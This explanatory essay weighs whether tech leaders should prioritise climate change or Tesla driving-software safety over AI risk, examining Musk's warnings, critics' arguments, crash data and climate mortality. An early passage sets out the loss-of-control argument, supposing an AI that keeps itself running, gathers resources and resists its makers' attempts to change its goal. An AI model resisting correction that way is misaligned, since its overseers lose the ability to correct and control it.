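# Should Tech Leaders Put Climate Change and Self-Driving Car Safety Ahead of AI Risk?

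## What does the objection say, and where did it come from?

Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human civilization. Other technology leaders have joined him. AI risk is the danger that advanced AI escapes human control, or that people misuse it, with catastrophic results. Some critics think this danger is imaginary, but many others object that these leaders should first deal with a more immediate problem, usually climate change or the safety of Tesla cars whose software does part of the driving. This is the competing-priorities objection.

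### Musk's warnings

On 24 October 2014, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium asked Musk for his thoughts on AI. Musk guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat", Silicon Republic reported, and compared its development to "summoning the demon". He added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight.

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. In the philosophical study *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve the term for extinction, because most people in the public debate are arguing about extinction. Musk's fears were broader. In 2016, he worried about life under the despotic control of an AI, "or the people controlling the computer", according to Leaf (2017) in *Elon Musk Fears A.I.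 He Isn’t the Only Genius to Worry*. Such rule could permanently destroy humanity's prospects even if humanity survived for a very long time.

That remark touches both of the routes to catastrophe that Swoboda and colleagues describe. One is accident or misuse. AI might, for example, enable a small group to design a lethal pathogen. The other is loss of control. The argument is roughly that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want a machine to do, and that a machine with almost any goal will do better at it by staying switched on and gathering resources. So when its makers notice that they gave it the wrong goal and try to change it, the machine may resist, and if it is by then far more capable than they are, it may succeed. AI risk also includes disasters that are not existential, such as a pathogen that kills tens of millions of people but leaves everyone else to rebuild.

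In July 2017 Musk took the warning to the governors of the US states. NPR (2017) reported that he told them AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that regulators could not wait for a disaster before acting. He wanted the government to start by finding out what researchers were doing. In *Elon Musk Just Called A.I. the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, Posky quotes him making a stronger demand, that regulators tell every company to pause and make sure its work was safe. Otherwise, Musk said, shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster.

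### Calo's reply

By then critics had been telling Musk for two years that he had his priorities wrong. In July 2015 the AI entrepreneur Chris Nicholson called his campaign an "unfortunate distraction" from global warming and nuclear proliferation. *Here's Why Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI* (Durusau, 2015) excerpts Nicholson's post. After the speech to the governors, Ryan Calo, a University of Washington law professor who works on robotics policy, brought up self-driving cars. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes him as saying he always found it interesting that Musk warned of deadly machines "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving".

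Calo was presumably thinking of a May 2016 crash in Florida that killed a man whose Tesla was running Autopilot, the company's driving software. Musk was easy to criticize. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a dinner in November 2014 at which Musk told Facebook's AI researchers that the technology was dangerous. A few weeks later he called one of them, Yann LeCun, to ask who could work on self-driving at Tesla.

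"Self-driving" was the wrong word for the car, though, because Autopilot is driver assistance: software that steers and brakes while a human must watch the road and stay responsible. Automated driving is software that does the whole driving task, with no human watching the road. Even *Elon Musk: Threat or Menace Part 3* (2023), a blog post hostile to Musk, classes Autopilot as driver assistance. The difference affects who is to blame for a death. When a car with driver assistance crashes, the software may have failed, the human may have stopped watching, or the maker may have led the human to believe that watching was unnecessary. The blogger accuses Musk of misrepresenting what the software can do. Whatever the cause, such a crash differs from AI risk as defined above, because a program that misreads a road can kill only the people on that road. Musk himself separated narrow AI from general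 AI in 2018, when he answered a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker about Tesla's cars, as Fortune (2018) reported.

Calo had a good deal more to offer than a jibe. The same year he published a guide for policymakers, and Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, set out what he thought they should be studying:

- justice and equity, for example whether software that helps to sentence criminal defendants treats them fairly;
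- the use of force, above all how much control a human must keep over a decision to kill;
- safety and certification, which is where cars come in;
- privacy and power, since AI can infer intimate facts from innocuous data and favours the firms that hold the most data;
- taxation and the displacement of labour.

Calo also wanted governments to acquire expertise and remove laws, such as those on trade secrets, that keep outsiders from testing proprietary systems. His list has no heading for climate change. He was asking policymakers to shift their attention from a remote AI danger to present AI harms, while people like Nicholson demanded that they look away from AI altogether.

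Members of Congress had argued for embracing driverless cars that were safer than human drivers. Calo thought this standard inadequate. He asked whether the cars should be safer than a human alone or a human with the latest safety features, whether they should be safer on average or in all driving conditions, and how much safer they should be before the law tolerates or encourages them. Someone must then check that a car meets the standard, and that could be the government, an independent tester or the manufacturer. He saw choosing the standard as a policy question that engineering could not settle.

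Calo did not think that AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future. He wrote that nothing in the machine learning of 2017 pointed the way to fully modelling the intelligence of even a lower mammal. He also found it odd that the machine pessimists imagined was primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet advanced enough to outwit everyone on Earth. But he granted that if there was even a remote chance of catastrophe, "perhaps we should pay some attention to the issue". He thought the best argument against dwelling on the apocalypse was its opportunity cost, meaning the value of what people could have done with that effort instead.

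Calo returned to the point in Undark in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatories included executives of companies that build AI. Calo said that people can in theory attend to both immediate and long-term dangers, but that in practice "money and attention are finite". He added that the signatories had seemed to acknowledge this by choosing the word "priority".

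### The argument in four steps

Calo, Nicholson and the others wrote remarks and essays, and none of them laid the objection out as a formal argument. It can go like this:

1. A leader's time, money and influence are limited.
2. Another danger, such as climate change or unsafe cars, deserves them more than AI risk does.
3. Attention to AI risk takes them away from that danger.
4. So the other danger should come first.

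Few people would dispute that a leader's means are limited. The conclusion also requires that climate change deserve more of those means and that warnings about AI take some of them away. If the warnings take nothing from climate change, a leader can do both, and there is little reason to put one first. If they do take something but AI is the greater danger, then shifting means toward AI is an improvement.

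Critics tend to pass over the premise that attention to AI risk takes away from other problems, perhaps because one reading of it is trivially true. An hour that Musk spends on AI is an hour that he does not spend on anything else, but he could as easily have spent it on rockets as on car safety. A speech to governors also takes very little of the speaker's time. If it sets back climate policy, it does so because governors, the press and donors neglect the climate afterwards, which is a claim about how other people behave. Calo's observation that money and attention are finite supports the first step of the argument but doesn't show that people behave this way.

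The conclusion can also be stronger or weaker. A critic might mean that leaders should say nothing about AI until somebody has dealt with the other danger, or only that the other danger should get more attention than AI risk. Calo allows AI risk some attention, so he must mean something like the weaker version.

### Three claims that critics run together

People who make the objection usually make one or more of three claims, which I will call the ranking claim, the diversion claim and the responsibility claim. I name them separately because they need different evidence.

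The ranking claim is that the other danger is worse or more urgent than AI risk. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, made it in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He had surveyed 300 AI researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to be at least 50 years away, and he concluded that the problem needed no immediate attention, while biased algorithms and autonomous weapons did. Urgency is a weaker ground than severity because what is urgent changes over time, and a 2017 survey cannot settle the priorities for 2026. A 2025 commentary from Brookings, the Washington research institute, allows for such changes. It argues that policymakers should give most of their effort to more urgent AI risks for now, but will need measures against existential risks as systems approach human-level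 intelligence.

A ranking claim can be true even if the leader has no product to fix and diverts no attention. For example, climate change could do more harm than AI even if a leader who sells harmless accounting software gave speeches about AI that made nobody care less about the climate. To test a ranking, one needs to know how likely each harm is, how bad and how soon. For cars there are crash records, which researchers must compare with the crashes that human drivers would have had without the software. Musk relied on that comparison in 2018 when, as Metz reports, he scolded the press for ignoring the deaths that the technology could prevent. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so estimates have to rely on forecasts, tests of existing systems and argument.

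The diversion claim is that talk of AI risk causes people to neglect something else. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made this claim when he told Discover that Musk's "obsession" was a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. People can make the claim and still take AI risk seriously, as the futurist Martin Ford did in the same article when he called Musk's concerns legitimate but a distraction. Mind Matters' *The Irony in Musk's AI Distrust* (2023) summarizes a Slate essay in which Edward Niedermeyer argued that the neglected danger was Tesla's own driving software.

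Now suppose that a legislature cancels a hearing on lead pipes to hear our software seller talk about AI, and that AI really is the greater danger. The talk has diverted attention from the pipes, and the legislators may have been right to allow that. But the ranking claim is false, and the seller still has no harm to repair.

Showing that talk of existential risk diverts effort from present harms requires evidence of cause. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the supposed effect exists, whether such talk produced it, and whether it really draws effort away from those harms. They apply this test to the claim that the talk inflates investment in AI. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that the warnings were responsible and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. That seems right, though one of them, Risto Uuk,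 works for the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk think tank to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. Their finding about investment also settles little about whether the warnings affected public worry, press coverage or legislation. Testing that would mean comparing how much attention other dangers received after the warnings with how much they would have received without them.

Calo's remark about the dead driver fits best with the responsibility claim, that leaders should fix the harm their own products do before they turn to anything else. This claim need not depend on the size of the danger. If a carmaker sells brakes that fail and kill a few people a year, its chief executive owes those customers a repair, even if AI is a much greater danger and his speeches about AI don't take any engineers away from fixing the brakes. The useful evidence would show whether the software caused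 the crash, what the company knew, what it told drivers, and what it could have changed. Such evidence can establish fault, but it can't settle the moral question of whether fault creates a duty that comes before all others.

Critics often also accuse those who warn about AI risk of self-interest. Calo suggested in Undark that AI companies find a hypothetical threat easier to discuss than the harms they already cause, and that "doomsaying is great marketing", though he thought most of the signatories he knew were sincere. A self-interested warning can still be correct, so the accusation is a reason to check the warning against other evidence, but not by itself a reason to rank AI risk higher or lower.

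The claims also have different implications for Musk. If only the responsibility claim holds, he must make Autopilot safe but can keep warning about AI as much as he likes. If the problem is diversion, he might do better to change how he warns, or whom he warns, than to stop warning. Only the ranking claim gives him a reason to shift his effort to another danger because that danger is greater, and he would still need to know that his effort could help there.

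## Is Tesla's driving software the more urgent AI danger?

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems (Perrigo, 2023, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*). Earlier that year he had told a conference in Dubai that AI was "a bigger risk to society than cars or planes or medicine". The newsletter aiinbusiness quotes the remark in *Elon Musk, an OpenAI Cofounder, Now Leads Call for an AI Development* and criticizes him for leaving out Tesla's own software. Niedermeyer, who has written a book about Tesla, went further in his Slate essay and called that software the most immediate AI danger. Calo had made the point by citing one driver's death, but Niedermeyer explained why he expected more deaths as the software improved.

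### How better software could kill more people

Tesla sells two driver-assistance packages. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also steers through city streets and responds to traffic lights, but despite its name, a human must supervise it.

Niedermeyer conceded that neither package had killed hundreds of people by 2023, and he attributed this to their faults. In the passage that Mind Matters quotes, he calls them "incredibly janky and unreliable systems" that make a mistake every couple of miles, so drivers remember not to trust them. He worried about what would happen once the software could go a few hundred miles between errors. A driver would have little reason to expect an error on any given day, so he would relax, perhaps look at his phone, and not be watching when the software made a mistake he could not have predicted.

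A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles, and a wary driver fails to correct one mistake in 100,000. The car crashes once every million miles. The software then improves to one mistake every 1,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and misses one in 500. The car now crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before. If the bored driver missed only one in 5,000, the car would crash once every five million miles, a fifth as often as at first. So Niedermeyer's conclusion depends on whether drivers' attention falls faster than the software's error rate, and that has to be measured.

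Drivers who supervise a car that nearly always drives well will probably pay less attention over time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth gave people a similar job, asking them to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Someone who is steering also already knows where the car is heading and how hard it is braking, while a supervisor must notice that something is wrong, work out what the car is doing and then take control, possibly within a second or two. *What Elon Musk Misses About Self-Driving Cars* (Griffith, 2016) reports that Google argued on these grounds that partial automation is more dangerous than a car with no steering wheel.

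### The Florida crash of 2016

Joshua Brown, probably the driver Calo had in mind, died in a way that fits this pattern. His Tesla was driving itself along a highway when a truck crossed in front of it. The sensors did not detect the trailer, and the car drove into it. The truck driver said Brown had been watching a film. Griffith writes that Tesla had told owners to stay in control, but that many slept, read or watched films anyway.

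Tesla called the death a "statistical inevitability", and Musk told a Fortune writer to "do the bloody math". Tesla drivers had covered more than 130 million miles on Autopilot with one known death, while ordinary cars had about one death per 100 million miles. But one death is too few to establish a rate. If fatal crashes occur at random, the 95% confidence interval for Autopilot's true rate runs from one death per five billion miles to more than four per 100 million, so Autopilot could have been far safer than ordinary driving or four times as deadly.

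Tesla and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates crashes, also disagreed about who was to blame. The blog post *Every billionaire is a con artist* (2022) quotes an interview in which Niedermeyer sums up Tesla's view that drivers like Brown chose to be distracted. He says the Board rejected this because decades of research had shown how people behave when they supervise automation. The Board's argument is stronger. If a maker can foresee that many drivers will stop watching, a warning in the manual will not prevent the resulting crashes, though it may shift the blame for them.

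### What regulators and juries have found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, later found the same weakness on a larger scale. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to give inattentive Autopilot users stronger warnings. In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to the recall, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

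Electrek reported that by March 2026 NHTSA had three open investigations into FSD: one into crashes in poor visibility, one into traffic violations and one into how Tesla reports crashes.

The visibility investigation bears most directly on Niedermeyer's argument. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, which glare, fog and dust can blind. The software should detect this and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. A letter from NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), adds that the drivers may not have known that the software was impaired or that they had to intervene. This is a little different from complacency, because even an attentive driver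 who notices the glare cannot tell whether it is impairing the cameras.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has since moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, which it must complete before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

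NHTSA opened the traffic-violation case in October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the case covers about 2.88 million cars. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports that the agency knew of 58 incidents, including cars that ran red lights or drove the wrong way. In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, according to correspondence that NHTSA (2026) published. The 8,313 records are not a count of violations, because Tesla's keyword search had also caught many unrelated records.

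Deaths are hard to count. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified further deaths in federal records, though the public versions contain redactions. Software that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it. But NHTSA suspects that the visibility crashes are under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying every crash with FSD engaged.

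In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

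Tesla has appealed, blaming the driver's recklessness and denying any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both sides could be partly right, and the jury's division of fault allows for that.

### Why Tesla's crash rates are hard to compare

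Tesla's own figures look much better. They cover 9.48 billion miles with FSD engaged in North America over twelve months, and 1,579 major collisions, meaning those in which an airbag or another restraint fired. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives these rates from the October 2026 edition:

| Driver | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
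| FSD with a human supervising | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Human in a Tesla with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Human in a Tesla without them | 845,915 | 285,435 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 | 225,322 |

On this basis, Tesla claims that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than the average. But a human driving a Tesla with features such as automatic emergency braking already goes three times as far as the average between major collisions, and FSD goes three times as far as that human. FSD itself therefore accounts for at most a factor of three.

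The national average is a poor benchmark in any case. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that it describes cars more than 12 years old, and he dismisses the 2025 edition of Tesla's figures as "marketing puffery". But the errors don't all favour Tesla. Its cars record their own collisions, while the average depends on government data, and Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Left uncorrected, this underreporting would make human drivers look safer than they are. Tesla's counting rules are also reasonably strict. It attributes a crash to FSD if the software was active at any moment in the five seconds before impact, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

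The comparison with other Teslas is better, though the type of road can distort it. Suppose a human and the software are equally good, each having one major collision per million miles in cities and one per five million on highways. If the software does 80% of its driving on highways and the human only 20%, the software will seem more than twice as safe. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard that supports the company's requests for regulatory exemptions, avoids this problem by comparing the two on each class of road. In that comparison, the rate of major collisions is still 40 to 69% lower with FSD than with a human driving a Tesla that has active safety features.

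Drivers, however, choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in snow or before a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as human driving. The human supervisor also catches some of the software's mistakes, so the rate measures how the two perform together, not how the software would do alone.

If complacency had already outweighed the improvement in the software, as Niedermeyer predicted it would, Teslas with FSD engaged should crash more often than Teslas with a human driving, but they appear to crash less often. This is evidence against his prediction so far, although it comes from Tesla, which has a great deal to gain. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let outsiders check the comparison.

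He was also writing about the future, and the trend may be starting to support him. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026) counts 414 crashes off the highway with airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% on a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Motorhead says that crashes are growing faster than miles. Part of the reason could be that city driving is harder and the share of FSD miles off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in a year. A worsening crash rate also doesn't establish the title's claim that the software is less safe than a human driver.

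### Cars with nobody at the wheel

A driverless taxi has no human supervisor to become complacent. Tesla has run a taxi service with no safety employee on board since January 2026. In July, the company's AI chief claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 18 October the total had reached 3.1 million miles, about two thirds of them in Austin, Texas.

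Tesla reports that in those miles its robotaxis injured nobody, deployed no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries over the same distance. But Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that the injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital.

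NHTSA has 43 crash reports for the service. The median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). Dividing those 43 reports by 3.1 million miles would not give a valid crash rate. Some of the crashes happened with a safety monitor on board, and Tesla's total excludes such miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

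None of this can show whether the robotaxis are less deadly than human drivers, because deaths are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the necessary mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a driverless car is exactly that deadly. Its chance of a death in any one mile is p = 0.0000000109, so its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than the average, one needs a run without deaths so long that an average car would manage it only 5% of the time:

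(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Tesla's robotaxis have driven 3.1 million miles, about 1% of that distance. An average car would have a 97% chance of driving 3.1 million miles without killing anyone, so the absence of deaths is almost no evidence of safety. The absence of injuries is stronger evidence. If Tesla is right that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury collisions, a car of average safety would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing none. This assumes that Tesla counted the human collisions by the same first-contact rule. Tesla expected only 0.52 collisions with pedestrians and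 cyclists, so an average driver would have had about a 59% chance of hitting none.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far more evidence. When Tesla reached a million unsupervised miles, Waymo was some 200 million ahead, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'*. That is still short of 275 million, but researchers can study injuries with fewer miles. In *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo, so the study isn't independent, but it was peer-reviewed, it compared driving on similar roads, and Waymo's cars had no human to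 catch their mistakes. Tesla's robotaxi figures have had no such review. If Waymo's results hold up, the danger that Niedermeyer described comes from selling half-finished automation to people who have to supervise it, and is not inherent in driving software.

### Does caution cost lives too?

Tesla's defenders can accept that its software kills people and still want it on the road. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer gave them an argument when a New York Times Magazine reporter asked him about Autopilot, in a reply quoted in Defector's *How Not To Interrogate The Ethics Of Tesla’s Busted Autopilot Technology*. Singer said that even if Autopilot and human drivers were equally deadly, people should prefer the software, provided that data from crashes and near misses would make the next version safer. He compared it to experimental surgery, in which the first patients may die but later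 ones benefit, and added that the surgeons need their patients' informed consent.

Suppose that 10,000 people a year die on a country's roads and that mature driving software would halve that number. If an early release causes 200 deaths but brings the mature version forward by a year, it saves a net 4,800 lives. A regulator who forbids the release prevents those 200 deaths but allows 5,000 others, which nobody will trace to the decision.

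Defector objects that the reporter then asked whether Tesla's drivers had given informed consent, even though drivers are not the only people at risk. Singer's patients correspond to everyone else on the road, including Naibel Benavides Leon, who had not agreed to test anything.

That is right about who bears the risk, but a strict demand for consent would also rule out learner drivers, since pedestrians don't individually consent to sharing the road with them. A government accepts that risk on pedestrians' behalf and makes learners follow rules and pass a test. Bystanders have a claim to similar protection from self-driving cars, which brings back Calo's question of who checks that a car is safe enough. American carmakers mostly check their own cars. In September 2026 Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no fixed steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin after certifying it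 without outside approval. Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) explains that the law allows this, though Tesla could have applied for an exemption first, as its rival Zoox did. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the audit's purpose as examining the data behind Tesla's certification.

Singer's argument also depends on the company learning from its failures. Tesla does issue updates after crashes, but NHTSA found in the visibility case that Tesla cannot reliably identify all its crashes, so it will learn less from them than Singer assumed. The argument also depends on the early deaths being necessary. Waymo tested its cars with trained safety drivers instead of asking customers to supervise them, and if its injury record is as good as it looks, there was a less dangerous way to reach safe automation.

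The appeal over the Florida verdict has revived this dispute. Business groups warn that such awards could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have clients' interests to protect. Even a company that expects to pay for the deaths its software causes can release the software early if it believes the benefits are large enough.

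### Urgent, but bounded

Niedermeyer was right that the danger is immediate. The software has contributed to deaths, it runs in millions of cars, and NHTSA has described a specific fault that Tesla may be able to fix. If Tesla waits another year, some drivers will drive into glare or fog without a proper warning.

The harm from FSD also has a rough limit. FSD covered 9.48 billion miles in a year, and at the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance would involve about 103 deaths. If supervised FSD were twice as deadly as the average, which Tesla's crash rates give no reason to believe, it would add about 100 deaths a year at its present mileage. That would be a scandal, but even ten times the mileage would add only about 1,000. This estimate assumes that cars fail separately. A faulty update or a hacker could affect many cars on the same day and might kill far more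 people, though drivers could stop using the software and Tesla could withdraw it.

NHTSA can also demand records from Tesla and seek recalls, and courts can award damages. Both are slow. NHTSA opened the visibility investigation in October 2024 and was still asking Tesla for documents in July 2026. But regulators and courts let people count the harm, argue about its causes and correct it afterward, whereas a catastrophe that killed most of humanity might leave nobody able to do that.

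None of these facts establishes how likely such a catastrophe is. Niedermeyer contrasted the "prosaic danger" of cars with a machine consciousness that people "struggle to even theorize about", and he was right that the evidence about cars is better. Better evidence justifies more confidence in an estimate of the harm, but it doesn't make the harm larger. A danger that might arrive in twenty years can also be urgent if the precautions would take that long to build.

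## Does climate change have the stronger claim on attention?

Driving software can kill a limited number of people, but a warming climate affects everyone, so climate change competes more strongly with AI risk for attention. Musk's early critics mentioned it mostly in passing. In her 2017 open letter to Musk, *Dear Elon–Forget Killer Robots. Here’s What You Should Really Worry About*, Caroline Sinders gave climate change one sentence, saying that the only winters worth worrying about were the harsher ones it would bring. The rest of the letter was about biased software, lost jobs and a death in a Tesla.

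Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the full argument in September 2026, when warnings from people inside the AI companies filled the news. She wrote in an essay that AI was taking up everyone's attention although climate change was the more concrete danger. Climate change, she argued, is an existential threat that already kills people, while the threat from AI is hypothetical. She pointed to that summer's heat waves in Europe and to a glacier collapse in Nepal. Chico Harlan reported her essay in a New York Times article comparing the two dangers, which The Star also published as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026).

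Other climate writers were less dismissive of AI risk. Bhattacharya and Bera, who produce a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, said the odds of AI catastrophe people were quoting at the time were mathematically unscientific but high enough to take seriously.

The case for putting climate change first is that it already kills people, its science is settled, its remedies exist, and AI catastrophe is still conjecture. Few people have tested whether these facts justify the ranking. One reason may be that those who fear warming and those who fear AI form two almost separate groups that rarely engage with each other, as the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026) observed in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*.

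### How many people does climate change kill?

Western Europe had five heat waves in the summer of 2026, according to Yoder's *The world is adapting to extreme heat — but not nearly fast enough* (2026). Truthdig's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil in Ruining Summer* reported at least 1,300 deaths in one of them. Breakthrough Journal's *About Last Summer* put the summer's excess deaths at more than 30,000.

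Part of the gap comes from counting one heat wave instead of a whole summer. But early tolls also tend to be too low, because heat often kills by straining the heart or lungs, and the doctor may record only a heart attack. To include the missed deaths, statisticians estimate how many people would have died in an ordinary summer and subtract that from the actual number. If a city usually has 1,000 deaths in July and has 1,200 in a very hot one, the excess is 200.

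Some of these heat deaths would have happened without climate change, because Europe had hot summers before people warmed the planet. To isolate the effect of warming, Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues used records from 732 places in 43 countries to work out how deaths rise with temperature. They then calculated how many people would have died at the temperatures that climate models give for a world without human emissions. Their study, published in Nature Climate Change in 2021, attributed 37% of heat deaths between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused warming. Applying that share to Europe's 30,000 deaths gives about 11,000. The true number is probably higher, because the planet has warmed further since then. But cold still kills more people worldwide than heat does, and a full account would subtract the winter deaths that warming prevents.

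Stokes's other example is harder to assess. On 26 August 2026 a piece of glacier fell more than a kilometre above the Trishuli valley in Nepal, and the flood that followed killed over 1,400 people there and in Tibet, according to Down To Earth's *The sky we stopped watching*. The New Republic's *Is Nepal a Turning Point in Climate Coverage?* reported another 4,000 missing. Nepal's foreign minister blamed global warming. Warming destabilizes mountain ice, but Service95 cautions that it will take a while to establish what part climate change played in this collapse.

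The flood destroyed four monitoring stations. The last working gauge raised no alarm because its threshold was 7.3 metres and it recorded 6.57. It measured the river's height but not how fast the water was rising. A better gauge might have saved people, whatever made the ice fall, and Down To Earth adds that disasters kill nearly six times fewer people where warning systems are strong. Europe's heat deaths also suggest that protection works. The 2003 heat killed at least 70,000 people, over twice the toll of 2026, although Breakthrough Journal says the 2026 heat lasted longer and the nights were hotter.

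In a widely cited 2014 forecast, the World Health Organization estimated that climate change would cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. Its researchers modelled deaths from child malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress among the elderly, with and without further warming. They left out wars, economic crises and most other indirect effects, so the total could be far too low. It could also be too high if poor countries grow richer and healthier than the models assumed.

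This evidence supports Stokes's claim that climate change already kills more than it supports the contrast she draws with AI. Cutting emissions today would not have saved anyone in the Trishuli valley and will save few people next summer, because the warming that endangers them has already happened. According to The New Republic, the UN Environment Programme announced in September 2026 that even unprecedented cuts would leave the world at least 1.8°C warmer than before industrialization. Air conditioning and river gauges can protect people now, while emissions cuts mostly protect people decades from now. The case for cuts therefore also depends on a forecast, though a much better one than anybody has for AI.

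### What is settled, and what is not

The forecast is better because scientists understand why the planet warms. Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas traps heat, and measurements confirm the warming that this physics predicts. *We Are Making the World More Unsafe for Our Children* (Bhattacharya, 2025) puts warming so far at about 1.3°C and the current rate at 0.27°C per decade. *The Machine That Heats the World It Promises to Save* (India Today NE) reports that the World Meteorological Organization sees a 91% chance that at least one year between 2026 and 2030 will exceed 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

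If the present rate continued, the world would be about 3.3°C warmer by 2100. Most projections are lower because they are based on falling emissions. Harlan reports 2.6°C on current policies and trends, and the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8°C in late 2025. Earlier projections were as high as about 4°C.

These are central estimates. Reality Studies gives a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C under present policies. The range is wide because the same emissions could cause more or less warming, depending on factors such as how clouds respond and how much carbon forests and oceans keep absorbing. A government could therefore keep all its promises and still face 3°C of warming.

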